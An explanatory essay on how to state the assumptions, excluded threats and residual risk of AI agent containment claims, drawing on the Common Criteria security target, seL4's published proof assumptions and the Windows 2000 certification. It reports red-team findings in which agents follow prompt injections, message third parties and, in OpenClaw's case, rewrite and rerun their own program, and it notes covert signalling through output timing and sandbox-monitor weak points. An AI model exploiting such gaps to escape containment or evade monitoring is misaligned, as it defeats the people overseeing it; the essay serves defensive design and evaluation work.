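# Stating the Assumptions, Excluded Threats and Residual Risk of AI Agent Containment, with Lessons from the Common Criteria

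## Containment claims and the Common Criteria security target

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a shell, a browser or a code repository. An agent asked to fix a bug may read the source files, run the tests, download a missing library, rewrite forty lines and run the tests again, with nobody approving most of these steps. Its mistakes therefore take effect in real systems. For example, it may delete a folder or send a password to a stranger. Containing an agent means limiting which systems it can reach and what it can do there, whatever the model attempts.

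Developers usually combine several measures to contain an agent. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, often a virtual machine, in which the agent's commands run without access to the rest of the computer. Network limits restrict the addresses the agent can connect to, sometimes to none. Narrow credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) limit what the agent can do on the systems it reaches. For example, a key might let it read a repository but not change it. Monitoring means people or other software watch the agent's actions and raise an alarm. Shutdown means somebody can stop the agent and revoke its access. Each measure depends on something outside itself. The sandbox depends on the host computer's software, the network limit on whoever wrote the list of addresses, and monitoring on a person who reads the alarm in time to prevent damage.

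A containment claim is a developer's statement that an agent cannot reach, or cause specified effects on, anything outside a set boundary. The claim "the agent is contained" is incomplete because readers must guess where the agent runs, which threats the developer considered, and under what conditions the claim holds. Suppose a company runs the same agent in the same sandbox on two machines. The first has no internet connection. On the second, an engineer has shared a folder from a laptop into the sandbox, and the folder holds a key to the company's cloud account. The claim is true of the first machine and probably false of the second. The claim also depends on the threat, since limits that stop a model from straying by accident may do little to stop a model that searches for a way out, or an outsider who plants instructions in a web page that the agent will read.

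Computer security had the same difficulty decades ago with the word "secure". The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) opens its chapter on evaluation by observing that anyone who calls a system secure presupposes some criteria, stated or not, to measure it against. The Common Criteria (2022), the international standard for evaluating IT security, is a long-running attempt to write those criteria down. Its central document is the security target, in which a developer states what is to be evaluated, against which threats, under which assumptions and to which requirements.

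The standard's examples are firewalls, smart cards, databases and operating systems, so applying it to AI agents is an analogy. The analogy is reasonable because the standard covers risks from both human and non-human activity, and its examples of what might harm an asset include computer processes and accidents as well as hackers. It calls any such source of harm a "threat agent". The term has nothing to do with AI, but the AI agent will often be the threat agent in a containment claim.

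### From the Orange Book to the 2022 edition

By the late 1960s, the US military wanted to run classified and unclassified work on the same shared computers. According to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), an expert task force reported in 1970 that the technology of the day could not protect classified information from uncleared users on such a machine. The government first paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s, it decided instead to publish criteria and have commercial vendors submit their ordinary products for evaluation. The criteria appeared in 1983 as the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. They graded products in classes from D (minimal protection) to A1 (verified design), and each class specified the features a product needed and the evidence its vendor had to supply.

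Vendors and evaluators soon read the classes differently. An early draft had named IBM's RACF, an access control product for mainframes, as a candidate for class C2. In 1984 evaluators rated it one class lower, apparently because it did nothing to keep data left over from deleted files out of new ones. An online forum on the meaning of the Orange Book gathered more than 2,500 entries. One from 1988, which Lipner quotes as typical of the evaluators' outlook, defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Under that definition, a vendor could not know the scope of an evaluation until it was over.

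France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published their own Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC) in 1991, and Canada followed with a national set in 1993. ITSEC already required a security target specific to each product, whereas the Orange Book had measured every product against a single scale. The American scheme admitted only American vendors and many other countries followed ITSEC, so a company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to go through evaluation twice. According to the history page of the Common Criteria portal, six governments (the four European ones, Canada and the United States) merged the three sets of criteria to end this duplication. The portal dates version 1.0 to 1994, while an archived US government page, *CC Documentation*, dates its publication for comment to January 1996 and version 2.0 to May 1998. The International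 Organization for Standardization then adopted version 2.0. By 2015 Lipner counted 17 countries that evaluated products under the standard and nine more that accepted the results.

The 2022 edition was the first major revision since 2017. It has five parts: the general model, a catalogue of security functions, a catalogue of ways to gain assurance, a framework for evaluation methods, and ready-made packages of requirements. A newer edition of the first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), appeared in May 2026. It lists updated terminology and corrections among its main changes and keeps the same order of clauses. The ND-iTC (2026), a working group of vendors, agencies, test laboratories and academics that writes requirements for network devices, issued its current firewall module in March, based on the 2022 text.

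### Who writes the document and who relies on it

The developer of the product writes the security target. An evaluator, normally a specialist laboratory, first examines the document and then examines the product against it. A certification body may inspect the laboratory's work and issue a certificate, a step that the standard leaves to national schemes. The last party is the customer, whom the standard calls the risk owner, because the customer's data are at stake if the product fails. A Swedish certificate of February 2026 shows the cast. FMV's *PP-Configuration for Network Device and SSL/TLS Inspection Proxy (STIP)* (2026), an entry in the Swedish defence materiel administration's register, names the network company F5 as sponsor and the laboratory atsec as evaluator. (The certificate covers a reusable set of requirements and not a product, but the roles are the same.)

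Before an evaluation, the security target fixes the scope. *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers* (Persson, 2024) describes it as the basis for agreement between developer and evaluator on exactly which security properties are in question. After the evaluation, a buyer can use it to see what the laboratory looked at. These two uses are in tension because an evaluator needs technical completeness and a buyer needs something readable, and the standard calls for both.

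The Common Criteria advises buyers, as risk owners, to check that the security problem in the security target matches their own, that their environment meets or can meet the conditions in it, and that their staff follow the developer's guidance when they install, configure and run the product. If any of these checks fails, they cannot rely on the assurance. Buyers should not rely on the certificate alone, because nobody else can make these checks for them.

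### The parts of a security target

A security target opens with an introduction that identifies the target of evaluation, meaning the exact product, version and configuration the claim covers. The introduction gives a short reference (the standard's invented example is "MauveCorp MauveRAM Database v5.12"), then an overview of a few paragraphs, then a description of several pages. Together these should leave the reader in no doubt about whether a given component or feature is inside the target. Everything outside it is the operational environment, including any parts of the same product that the developer left out. The target may be only part of a product, provided that nobody presents its evaluation as an evaluation of the whole.

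The standard also forbids a developer to label the target in a way that misleads customers. One of its examples is a "firewall" that works securely only if every user who can connect through it is benign. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a sandbox that contains the model only if the model does not try to escape.

The conformance claim comes next. In it, the developer states the edition of the standard and any protection profiles that the document follows. A protection profile is a reusable set of security requirements for a class of products. Customers or a technical community can write one for firewalls, for example, and each vendor then writes a security target for its own model. The profile determines how closely the vendor must follow it. Under exact conformance, the security target may contain nothing that the profile lacks. Strict conformance requires everything in the profile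 but permits additions. Demonstrable conformance accepts a different solution if the developer can show that it is equivalent or more restrictive. Profiles make products comparable and give vendors less choice over which threats to cover.

The security problem definition is the core of the document. It has three kinds of entry:

- A threat is an adverse action by a threat agent on an asset, for instance a well-equipped hacker who copies confidential files from a company network.
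- An organisational security policy is a rule that the customer, a legislator or a regulator imposes regardless of any particular threat, such as a national standard for encryption.
- An assumption is a condition on the operational environment that the claim takes as true and the evaluation does not test.

The Common Criteria treats this definition as axiomatic. The standard does not cover how the developer arrived at the list of threats, though a note in the same clause warns that the usefulness of the results depends strongly on the quality of the list. Evaluators can examine the document and find assumptions that are unrealistic for the type of product, but they start from the developer's statement of the problem.

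The security objectives then describe the solution in plain language and divide responsibility for it between the product and the customer. The product must meet the objectives for the target, and the evaluator checks that it does. The customer must meet the objectives for the operational environment. The evaluator does not check these, partly because checking everything would cost too much and partly because some of the surrounding equipment may already have passed its own evaluation. The customer can gain confidence in other ways. For example, if an operating system is secure only when outsiders can reach it by a single file-transfer protocol, the customer can buy an evaluated firewall and configure it to allow only that protocol. Where security depends on honest administrators, the customer can write penalties into their contracts.

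Security requirements restate the objectives for the target in standardised language. Functional requirements come from a catalogue of templates with blanks. One template requires, in essence, that the product detect when some number of failed login attempts has occurred. A protection profile may leave the number open, but a security target must fill it in, with 3 for example, which turns a vague intention to guard the login into something a tester can check. The environment's objectives are not restated this way, because nobody will test them under the standard.

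Assurance requirements come from a second catalogue and concern the evidence: which design documents the developer provides, who tests what, and how thoroughly the evaluator searches for vulnerabilities. Developers often choose them as a package called an evaluation assurance level, which is graded from 1 to 7. The grade reflects how deeply the evaluator examines the product, not how secure the product is. The package has to suit the security problem that the document describes. The standard gives an example of an inconsistent document, one that lists very capable attackers but requires little or no vulnerability analysis.

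The document ends with a summary of how the product implements each functional requirement. The rationale, given alongside the objectives and requirements, contains the argument that the parts fit together.

### The tracing rule on a firewall

A firewall stands between an organisation's internal network and outside networks, and passes or blocks traffic according to rules that an administrator sets. It is a convenient example because it has an older protection profile that is short and plain, the Information Assurance Directorate's *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Traffic Filter Firewall In Basic Robustness Environments* (2007). The table takes two threats, one assumption and two objectives from that profile. The policy is a federal rule that the profile mentions but does not list as a formal policy. The two objectives for the environment loosely paraphrase what the entries require,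 and the pairings are simplified.

| Part of the problem | Objective | Who must achieve it | Functional requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat T.MEDIAT: an unauthorised person sends forbidden traffic through the firewall and exploits machines on the internal network | O.MEDIAT: the firewall controls all traffic between users on the connected networks | The firewall | Information flow control |
| Policy: federal agencies use cryptographic modules that comply with the US standard FIPS 140-2 | O.ENCRYP: the firewall encrypts remote sessions with its administrator | The firewall | Cryptographic operation, completed with the AES cipher |
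| Threat T.TUSAGE: somebody configures or runs the firewall insecurely by accident | Train the administrators and give them clear procedures | The environment | None |
| Assumption A.SINGEN: no information flows between the networks except through the firewall | Join the networks at the firewall and nowhere else | The environment | None |

The tracing rule works in both directions. Each threat, policy and assumption must have at least one objective that addresses it, and each objective for the target must have at least one functional requirement. Conversely, an objective that addresses no part of the problem is spurious, and so is a requirement that serves no objective. An objective for the target may never address an assumption, because assumptions concern the surroundings, and anything the firewall does for itself is a function for the evaluator to test.

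A table that maps security objectives to threats does little to prove that the threats are countered, so the security target's author must also show that each threat is countered when all the objectives mapped to it hold. The Common Criteria counts a threat as countered even if the measures only reduce it or soften its effects, such as making backups or insuring the asset.

With the links and the justifications in place, the whole document supports one conditional statement:

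*(the target meets its requirements) and (the environment achieves its objectives) ⇒ (every listed threat is countered, every policy enforced and every assumption upheld)*

The evaluation gives grounds for believing only the first condition. Suppose an employee on the internal network connects an office computer to the internet through a mobile phone. A.SINGEN is now false, and an attacker can come in through the phone. Yet the firewall still meets every one of its requirements, and even T.MEDIAT remains countered, because the profile defines that threat as traffic sent *through* the firewall. Only the assumption rules out traffic that goes around it. A developer who sends an agent's traffic through a filtering proxy depends on the same kind of assumption and would do well to write it down.

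The rule also cannot detect a missing row. If the authors had left out T.MEDIAT, O.MEDIAT might have looked spurious, and deleting it too would have made the table consistent again. Tracing tests whether the solution fits the stated problem, so the reader must rely on the authors' judgement about the problem itself.

Newer profiles often drop the objectives for the target and trace threats straight to requirements, a format that the standard calls "direct rationale". In the ND-iTC module, the threat that an attacker sends malformed packets to crash a machine is traced to a requirement for stateful traffic filtering, in which the firewall tracks each connection and drops packets that belong to none. The module also has stated limits. Many firewalls have extra functions, such as filtering by application, and evaluators do not assess functions that the requirements omit. Outbound traffic matters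 most for an agent, and the working group concedes that blocking an outbound service by its port number achieves rather little, because an outside server can offer the same service on another port.

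## What the claim covers: system, property and adversary

The conditional statement behind a security target has a general form that needs only four letters:

*if A holds, then for every adversary in T, S keeps P*

*S* is the system, with its versions, settings and connections. *P* is the property the system must keep. *T* is the class of adversaries, which may include outsiders, careless employees or the model, and *A* is the set of assumptions about everything else. For a coding agent that works in a virtual machine, *S* might be a stated version of the virtual machine software, with networking off and one folder shared with the host computer. *P* might be that nothing on the host changes outside that folder. *T* could be any program the agent can write and run in the virtual machine. *A* would include the assumptions that the processor works as its manual describes and that staff never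 share a second folder.

The words "for every" make this a strong claim. A single program that changes a file elsewhere while A holds would refute it, but a thousand programs that fail to do so would not prove it. Much therefore depends on who belongs to T. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) lists three things people may mean by a secure system: that it withstands the attacks that actually occur over some period, all possible attacks, or every attack feasible for an adversary with specified computing power and means of observation. Many academics prefer the last meaning, while non-experts probably assume the second.

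### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Engineers who verify large programs piece by piece use the same form. They write a contract for each piece that states an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that the piece must keep while the assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies such contracts to agents. In one of its examples, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the agent refunds too much because the service sent a wrong limit, the assumption has failed. If the agent exceeds a correct limit, it has violated its guarantee. The paper's monitoring software records the two separately. Investigators of a containment failure should do the same, because they would fix a failed assumption by changing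 the system's surroundings and a violated guarantee by repairing the system itself.

The assumption has to hold throughout. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses a version of the theory in which a component may assume A, and must deliver its guarantee, at every time step. If an engineer shares a second folder for ten minutes, the claim does not cover those ten minutes or anything the agent left behind during that time.

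Contracts can also support one another, since one component's guarantee may be another's assumption. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes, however, that the simplest rule for joining two components does not support circular reasoning. Suppose a sandbox is secure on the assumption that a monitor stops every attempt to break out, and the monitor is reliable on the assumption that the sandbox keeps the agent away from it. The simplest rule cannot establish either guarantee, because each depends on the other.

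A and T both restrict what the system has to face, so a developer can make a claim easier to defend by adding to A or shrinking T. Murray and van Oorschot recommend keeping three things separate: conditions an operator can control (such as configuration), hypotheses about the domain (such as hardware that performs to specification), and expectations about the attacker. This helps expose what they call the moral hazard of making a proof work by reducing the attacker's capabilities.

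### Two ways to be true and worthless

Contradictory assumptions make a claim vacuous. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) defines a state as satisfying a contract if the assumption excludes that state or the guarantee holds in it. Contradictory assumptions exclude every state, so every system satisfies the contract. For example, a containment document might assume on page 2 that the sandbox has no network connection, and on page 9 that the agent downloads current libraries from a public server. No deployment meets both conditions, so the claim that the agent cannot read the payroll database would be true even without a sandbox.

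Xiao and colleagues call a contract compatible only if at least one environment can meet its assumptions. An agent's developer can apply this test without formal logic by naming one real deployment in which somebody checked every assumption at the same time. Consistent assumptions can still be useless in practice. Murray and van Oorschot borrow the term "dangling proof" for a proof about a protocol that nobody has implemented, and suggest it might also suit proofs whose assumptions no deployed system meets.

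A claim can also be worthless because its property is too narrow. Suppose P is that no process in the sandbox opens an outbound connection, and the agent has a tool that posts comments on a public issue tracker. The scaffold (the program that passes text to and from the model and carries out its tool calls) runs this tool outside the sandbox. If the agent pastes a customer's password into a comment, the password becomes public even though P still holds.

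In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tried sixteen attacks on four open-source agents. Only NemoClaw, which puts the whole agent in a sandbox and filters its network traffic, blocked requests to fetch arbitrary web addresses. But when the testers told it to send an unsolicited message to a third party, it did so through the ordinary chat channel.

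An agent can cause this kind of harm without breaking any individual rule. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design for an operating system for agents, gives the example of an agent that fetches data, has a model summarise it, writes the summary to a permitted document and uploads the document. Even if every step is allowed, the sequence may still leak a secret.

A formally precise property can still be the wrong one. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose that an agent supply, before every action, a machine-checkable proof that the action complies with an agreed contract. In their travel example, a travel agency's agent may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, which a model chosen by both parties at signing produces from photos and reviews. A bad hotel with flattering photos could get a high enough rating, and the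 agent could book it without breaching the contract. They acknowledge that enforcement cannot fix a contract with the wrong terms.

It is better to state P in terms of effects and to list every route, including tools, by which an effect can leave the system. P is then harder to establish, and for some tools the developer will have to state that the agent can post anything, but a customer can act on that information.

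### seL4: a proof with a published list of assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor and keeps other programs apart. It has roughly 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, where mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. The original proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C, according to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*. Its authors completed it in 2009 and established functional correctness, which means that the C code behaves as its specification describes and does nothing else. Later proofs showed that the compiled program matches the C code. Others showed that the kernel can enforce integrity (no program changes data without authorisation), availability (no program interferes with another's resources) and confidentiality (no program learns data without authorisation).

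In the four-letter form, P is one of these properties and T is any program running on top of the kernel, however hostile, within the powers the formal model allows it. S is narrower than the product's name suggests, because the proofs cover seL4 on a single processor core but not on several. Some properties are also proved only for some types of processor. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, did not complete the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm chips until August.

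The project publishes A on a page of its own, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main entries are these:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it. The code that manages the processor's caches is correct.
- About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel correctly and leave it in a consistent initial state.
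- Devices with direct memory access, which can write to memory without going through the processor, are absent or do not misbehave. Anyone who wants to attach such a device and keep the proof must verify its driver.
- The model captures every channel through which information could leak. The authors know this to be false. Programs can infer secrets from how long operations take, and the confidentiality proof does not cover these timing channels.

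The authors also acknowledge on the page that one part of the argument, about how the kernel uses memory, depends on their having found all the necessary conditions by hand. Most entries name a specific thing, several give its size, and the entry on devices includes instructions for integrators. The authors insist that assumptions "are not limitations or problems", since a reviewer can now examine a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines.

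seL4's record supports looking for flaws in unverified code and assumptions. Its maintainers report no functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009, but they report small defects in every class of unverified code, including boot code and hardware assumptions. Version 16.0.0, which seL4 (2026) announced in July as a release focused on validating assumptions, fixed two security flaws that had also affected verified configurations. The verifiers had assumed that cache maintenance was correct, and a flaw there could crash the system. They had also assumed that the kernel switches registers correctly between programs, and a flaw there let one program overwrite a value belonging to another.

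A published list can still be incomplete. In November 2012, researchers finished the proof that seL4 controls the flow of information between programs. They warned in writing that a channel might survive on some future platform if the processor had state that the kernel never read. Murray and van Oorschot recount that within a month of that warning, Anna Lyons discovered such a channel on the platform the researchers had verified. The theorem remained valid for the formal model of the processor, but the model omitted the state that created the channel.

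Customers must also meet certain conditions. If an integrator gives two programs write access to each other's memory, integrity is lost even though the kernel works perfectly. The information-flow proof requires device interrupts to be off, which is a severe restriction for many systems. Software that runs on top of the kernel adds further assumptions. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a verified library whose proof assumes that the kernel's calls behave in certain ways. Nobody had proved that they do, and work on that proof was still under way in July.

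seL4's maintainers warn that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Few readers seem to have taken this in. In February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" and "bug free", although a page explaining why the proofs guarantee no such thing ranked second in a search for them. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told them that he had needed about a week to understand the main theorem well enough to lecture on it. A developer of agents should assume that customers will read the headline and little else, and should put the most important assumptions in the headline.

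### Drawing the boundary around an agent

Before writing such a list, the developer has to decide what S contains, and definitions of an agent give limited help. *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plans and enforces rules as it runs, defines an agent as a model, a set of tools, the state of the external environment and a set of specifications. It usefully describes each tool by a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results. But a containment claim cannot adopt the whole definition, because the claim has to treat the external environment as outside S.

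As with a security target, evaluators examine only what is inside the boundary. For each component outside it, the developer must either assume that the component behaves correctly or design the system to withstand it when it does not.

| Component | If the developer puts it inside | If the developer leaves it outside |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Evidence about its behaviour is needed, and again for each new model | The claim assumes good behaviour or allows for any output |
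| Scaffold | Evaluators test whether it enforces limits on tool calls | The claim assumes that nobody, the agent included, has altered it |
| Tools | Everything a tool can do counts towards P | The claim ends at the tool call, whatever happens next |
| Sandbox | Evaluators try to break its isolation | The developer relies on the vendor's claim and must meet the vendor's assumptions |
| Credentials | Evaluators check what each key really permits | The claim assumes that each key permits only what its label says |
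| Package services (servers that supply software libraries) | Evaluators test the server as part of the barrier | The claim assumes that the agent cannot use the server to reach anything else |
| Monitors | The developer must measure what they miss and how quickly they act | The claim assumes that they work, or gives them no credit |
| Human reviewers | The developer needs evidence of how well people review at the actual workload | The claim assumes that reviewers read, understand and refuse when they should |

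Leaving components out of the system a claim covers makes the claim easier to establish but less informative. For example, a company may cut its agents off from the internet but let them fetch libraries from an internal package server that copies them from outside. That server connects to both the agents and the internet, so it is part of the barrier even if the system diagram omits it. A sensible rule is to include any component that accepts input from the agent and can reach things the agent can't reach directly. This rule also covers most tools and the scaffold.

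A boundary on a diagram also needs a mechanism in the machine to enforce it. Pirch and colleagues observe that in many current agents, the model's control loop, tools, memory and file access all run in a single trust domain, with nothing more privileged to separate them. When they told the agent OpenClaw to replace parts of its own program, it did so and ran the altered version after a restart. The other three agents they tested blocked this. For OpenClaw in its default configuration, a claim that puts the scaffold inside the boundary and the model outside would therefore depend on a boundary that the agent can remove.

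### The model as trusted part, user or adversary

In security, a trusted component is one whose failure would break the property, whether or not it deserves the trust. The best argument for treating the model as trusted in this sense is that it could do much of the possible harm within its permissions. An agent that may edit a repository can fix a bug or plant one, and a sandbox does not distinguish between the two edits. Xiao and colleagues therefore treat the agent as the component responsible for the guarantee. Another advantage of this choice is that a developer cannot dismiss the model's misconduct as the failure of an assumption that someone else was responsible for.

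Model behaviour also affects how many attacks succeed. All sixteen attacks that Pirch and colleagues tried on OpenClaw succeeded with the open-weight model Qwen3.5, while five succeeded with GPT-5.5 and the same prompts. On IronClaw, an agent designed around security, the same change of model reduced the count only from seven to six. The researchers did not rework the prompts for OpenClaw, and they expect that better ones would have done better. The main objection to relying on the model is that the claim covers every adversary in T, while training, as Ciliberto and colleagues put it, can make compliance more likely without guaranteeing it.

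Treating the model as a user of the system is a compromise. Operating systems serve people who make mistakes and fall for fraudulent emails, and they limit the damage by giving each user a restricted account. Pirch and colleagues build on this by comparing the model to the user, the scaffold to the kernel, and the tools to the system calls through which programs request the kernel's services. On this view, an agent that damages files it has permission to edit has not broken containment, just as an employee who deletes their own report has not hacked the company.

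The comparison fails in two ways. Companies restrain human users partly through contracts and the threat of dismissal, and Ciliberto and colleagues point out that legal obligations would not by themselves give an agent a reason to care about breaking them. Human users also rarely start obeying an outsider because of something they read in a document, but an agent may. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text in a web page or file, and the model follows it as an instruction. The outsider then decides how the agent uses the account, which still has the permissions of the person who set the task.

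For this reason, Pirch and colleagues go beyond the ordinary notion of a user and treat the model as "a completely untrusted component". They think manipulation-resistant models are out of reach for the foreseeable future, so the protections must work even when the model produces arbitrary output. Zhao and colleagues likewise assume that an attacker can run any code inside the agent's process. The main advantage of this position is that the argument need not depend on the model. Ciliberto and colleagues prove their guarantee for every agent, including malicious ones, so the same justification can still apply when a customer switches agents.

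Pirch and colleagues exclude attacks on the web page for managing the agent, because web security research covers these well, and they assume that the initial pairing between a user's account and the agent is secure. Their attacker has no physical control of the hardware and no direct access to the host or its files. They test direct attacks and set aside complex chains of steps, arguing that agents should withstand simple attacks first. These exclusions suit an outsider who sends messages or plants files better than they suit a hostile model. An agent with a shell may be able to open the management page on its own machine, and a capable model would be good at finding long chains of small steps. "Completely untrusted" therefore describes how much the protections may rely on the model, not the strength of attacker assumed, and it does not mean that anyone has tested them against a model trying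 its hardest.

Treating the model as an adversary also limits what a developer can promise. If the model has permission to edit a repository, the developer must expect sabotage there and can promise only that it won't spread further. The developer can't promise absolute secrecy either. Zhao and colleagues concede that an agent can signal through the timing and size of its outputs, or through its choice among several acceptable summaries, and that a system can only reduce the rate. Excluding a model from the trusted parts of a system does not always keep models out of them. The rating model in the travel contract makes the final decision on hotels, and many monitors are models as well. The same model can be an adversary as the agent and a trusted part as the monitor, so the developer has to decide whether to trust it in each role.

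A containment claim should treat the model as an adversary by default, because containment is meant to limit the agent whatever the model attempts. The harm the agent can do with its permitted tools needs a second claim, which treats the model as part of the system being evaluated and uses test results for that model as evidence. The developer should keep the two claims separate, so that good behaviour in tests never makes up for a weak sandbox. The second claim lapses when the model is replaced. The first still formally covers the new model, but if its evidence was that earlier attackers failed to get out, a more capable model is a reason to test the sandbox again.

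## Assumptions: what may be taken as given and what must be enforced

A claim that treats the model as an adversary still depends on conditions outside the system. The developer cannot evaluate all of them, so the claim has to assume some. The Common Criteria has rules about which conditions can be assumed, and most of these rules also suit AI agents.

### The rules and the reasons for them

Under the Common Criteria, an assumption may concern only the operational environment, never the behaviour of the target, because an evaluation checks what the developer asserts about the target. If a firewall vendor could assume that the firewall blocks forbidden traffic, the laboratory would have nothing left to check and every firewall would pass. The standard distinguishes physical, personnel and connectivity assumptions, for example that administrator consoles are in a restricted area, that users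 do not write down their passwords, and that the product has no connection to an untrusted network. The 2022 edition adds assumptions about parts of the same product that lie outside the target, such as hardware that the rest of the device can trust from startup.

Evaluators take assumptions as true because a laboratory examines one product and cannot inspect the server rooms and staff of every future customer. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria warns that unrealistic assumptions "can become unacceptable", which the same clause of the 2017 edition does not mention.

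Under the tracing rule, at least one objective for the environment must uphold each assumption, and the Common Criteria manual for evaluators requires a fail verdict if none does. The author must also explain why the objectives are enough to make the assumption true and how each one contributes. The rule turns a description, such as "the server is in a secure location", into an instruction that a customer can follow or ignore, such as "those responsible must keep the server in a locked room".

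In practice the rule is easy to satisfy. Under the manual, a justification can be as short as "Security Objective X directly upholds Assumption Y". In a 2008 draft of *Guidance for the production of protection profiles and security targets* (2017), a companion to the standard, ISO/IEC advises authors to reword each assumption about people or premises as an objective. An author can do that without considering how a customer would achieve the objective.

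The manual also requires assumptions to be described in enough detail for customers to tell whether their own environment matches them. Otherwise, customers may run the product where it cannot protect them.

When a security target follows a protection profile, a further rule stops the vendor from adding assumptions that leave to the customer what the profile expects from the product. Suppose a vendor sells a firewall that also sets up encrypted tunnels between offices. The vendor may add an assumption that customers handle the tunnels' keys securely, because the firewall profile does not cover tunnels. The vendor may not add an assumption that the firewall connects only to trusted devices, because the purpose of a firewall is to handle untrusted traffic. Vendors may also take on more than the profile requires. If a profile assumes that the customer's network protects some data in transit,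 a vendor can encrypt the data in the product and drop the assumption.

### One sentence in five roles

A reader who finds "the agent does not change the production database" in a design document cannot tell whether it describes a restriction in the software, an order to staff or a guess about the model. ISO/IEC's draft guide has wording rules that prevent this confusion. Under these rules, threats use "may", policies use "will", and assumptions are plain statements of fact. Functional requirements conventionally use "shall". The guide also warns against using "should" in an assumption, and that word often expresses a hope.

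| Role | The sentence rewritten | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The agent may use a key it finds in a shared folder to change the production database | The developer must show what counters this |
| Policy | Agents will change the production database only with an engineer's written approval | The target, its environment or both must enforce this, whether or not anyone expects an attack |
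| Assumption | No folder that staff share with the sandbox holds a key to the production database | The customer must make this true, and the evaluator does not test it |
| Requirement | The scaffold shall refuse every tool call that would change the production database | The evaluator tests this |
| Hope | The agent should have no reason to change the production database | Nobody has to do anything |

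An assumption can be worded as a fact and still be only a hope. "The agent has no interest in the production database" is an example, because no one is responsible for making it true.

A sentence can also change roles when the developer moves the boundary. If the scaffold has a built-in approval step, the policy on written approval leads to a requirement, and evaluators test the step. If the customer's own ticketing system handles approvals instead, the developer has to assume that it works. ISO/IEC's draft guide describes this effect and adds that one component's assumption is often another's policy. It also describes the common mistake of writing a policy for something the target cannot do. For example, a developer might state that "engineers will review every change" when nothing in the product makes them do so. That statement belongs among the assumptions, where customers will see that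 the review is their responsibility.

### Windows 2000 and the benign environment

On 29 October 2002, Microsoft (2002) announced a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000, covering "the broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system". The grade was EAL4, with an added requirement on how the company fixes reported flaws. Microsoft had spent several years and millions of dollars on it. The National Information Assurance Partnership, a US body, oversaw the evaluation. Its *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) records that the laboratory, SAIC, ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations and wrote further tests for areas it thought Microsoft had covered poorly.

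The certificate included conformance to the National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which carried over the requirements of the Orange Book's class C2 from 1985. The agency stated in the introduction that the profile suits "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community". It meant the profile for protection against inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security, and not for cases where hostile, well-funded attackers make determined attempts. The profile contains no list of threats, because the agency derived every objective from three policies. It does contain seven assumptions, and three of them matter most here:

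- A.COOP: authorised users act "in a cooperating manner in a benign environment".
- A.NO_EVIL_ADM: administrators are not careless, wilfully negligent or hostile, and they follow their instructions.
- A.PEER: every other system with which the product communicates is under the same management and the same security policy.

In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro paraphrased the profile's introduction as "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail", along with a warning to install nothing from a developer the buyer does not completely trust. Shapiro, who worked on operating system security at Johns Hopkins University, argued that an assurance level is useless to a buyer who does not know the requirements behind it. A program that reliably paints the screen red could earn EAL4 for doing so, but it would not help someone who needs a black screen. In his view, Microsoft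 had produced good evidence that Windows 2000 met its requirements, but those requirements were inadequate for most buyers, and the certificate was irrelevant to a machine on the internet.

Shapiro was developing a rival operating system design, but conceded that the profile was the most complete one then available for operating systems and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better. *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002), a message to the same mailing list, added that readers should take the profile's "moderate level of risk" to mean a low level, because the term came into use before machines were routinely online.

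Jarvis (2004) replied in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, agreeing that the profile was not enough for a system connected to the internet and asking who had ever said it was. Jarvis held that the standard was not to blame if people compared products by assurance level alone, because the security target sets out what the evaluation covers and anyone can download it. Jarvis also corrected Shapiro's claim that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. Evaluators at that level must examine a subset of the code.

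Jarvis was right that the limits were public. The National Security Agency put them in the profile's introduction, and Microsoft's *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security* repeats the assumptions and tells administrators to make sure their environment meets them. But Microsoft's announcement mentions neither the assumptions nor the profile. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) observed that the company had "heavily touted" the certificate, and many buyers probably saw only that publicity.

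Shapiro was right about the consequence, and A.PEER supports the argument better than the passage Shapiro quoted. A well-run company might have satisfied A.COOP, but no company could manage every mail server and website in the world, so A.PEER became false as soon as an employee visited an outside website. The 2017 edition of the Common Criteria gives a similar example of a misleading product label, an operating system for PCs that is secure only without a network connection. The Windows 2000 certificate did cover networks, but only those under a single management, and few people in 2002 bought an operating system for such a network alone.

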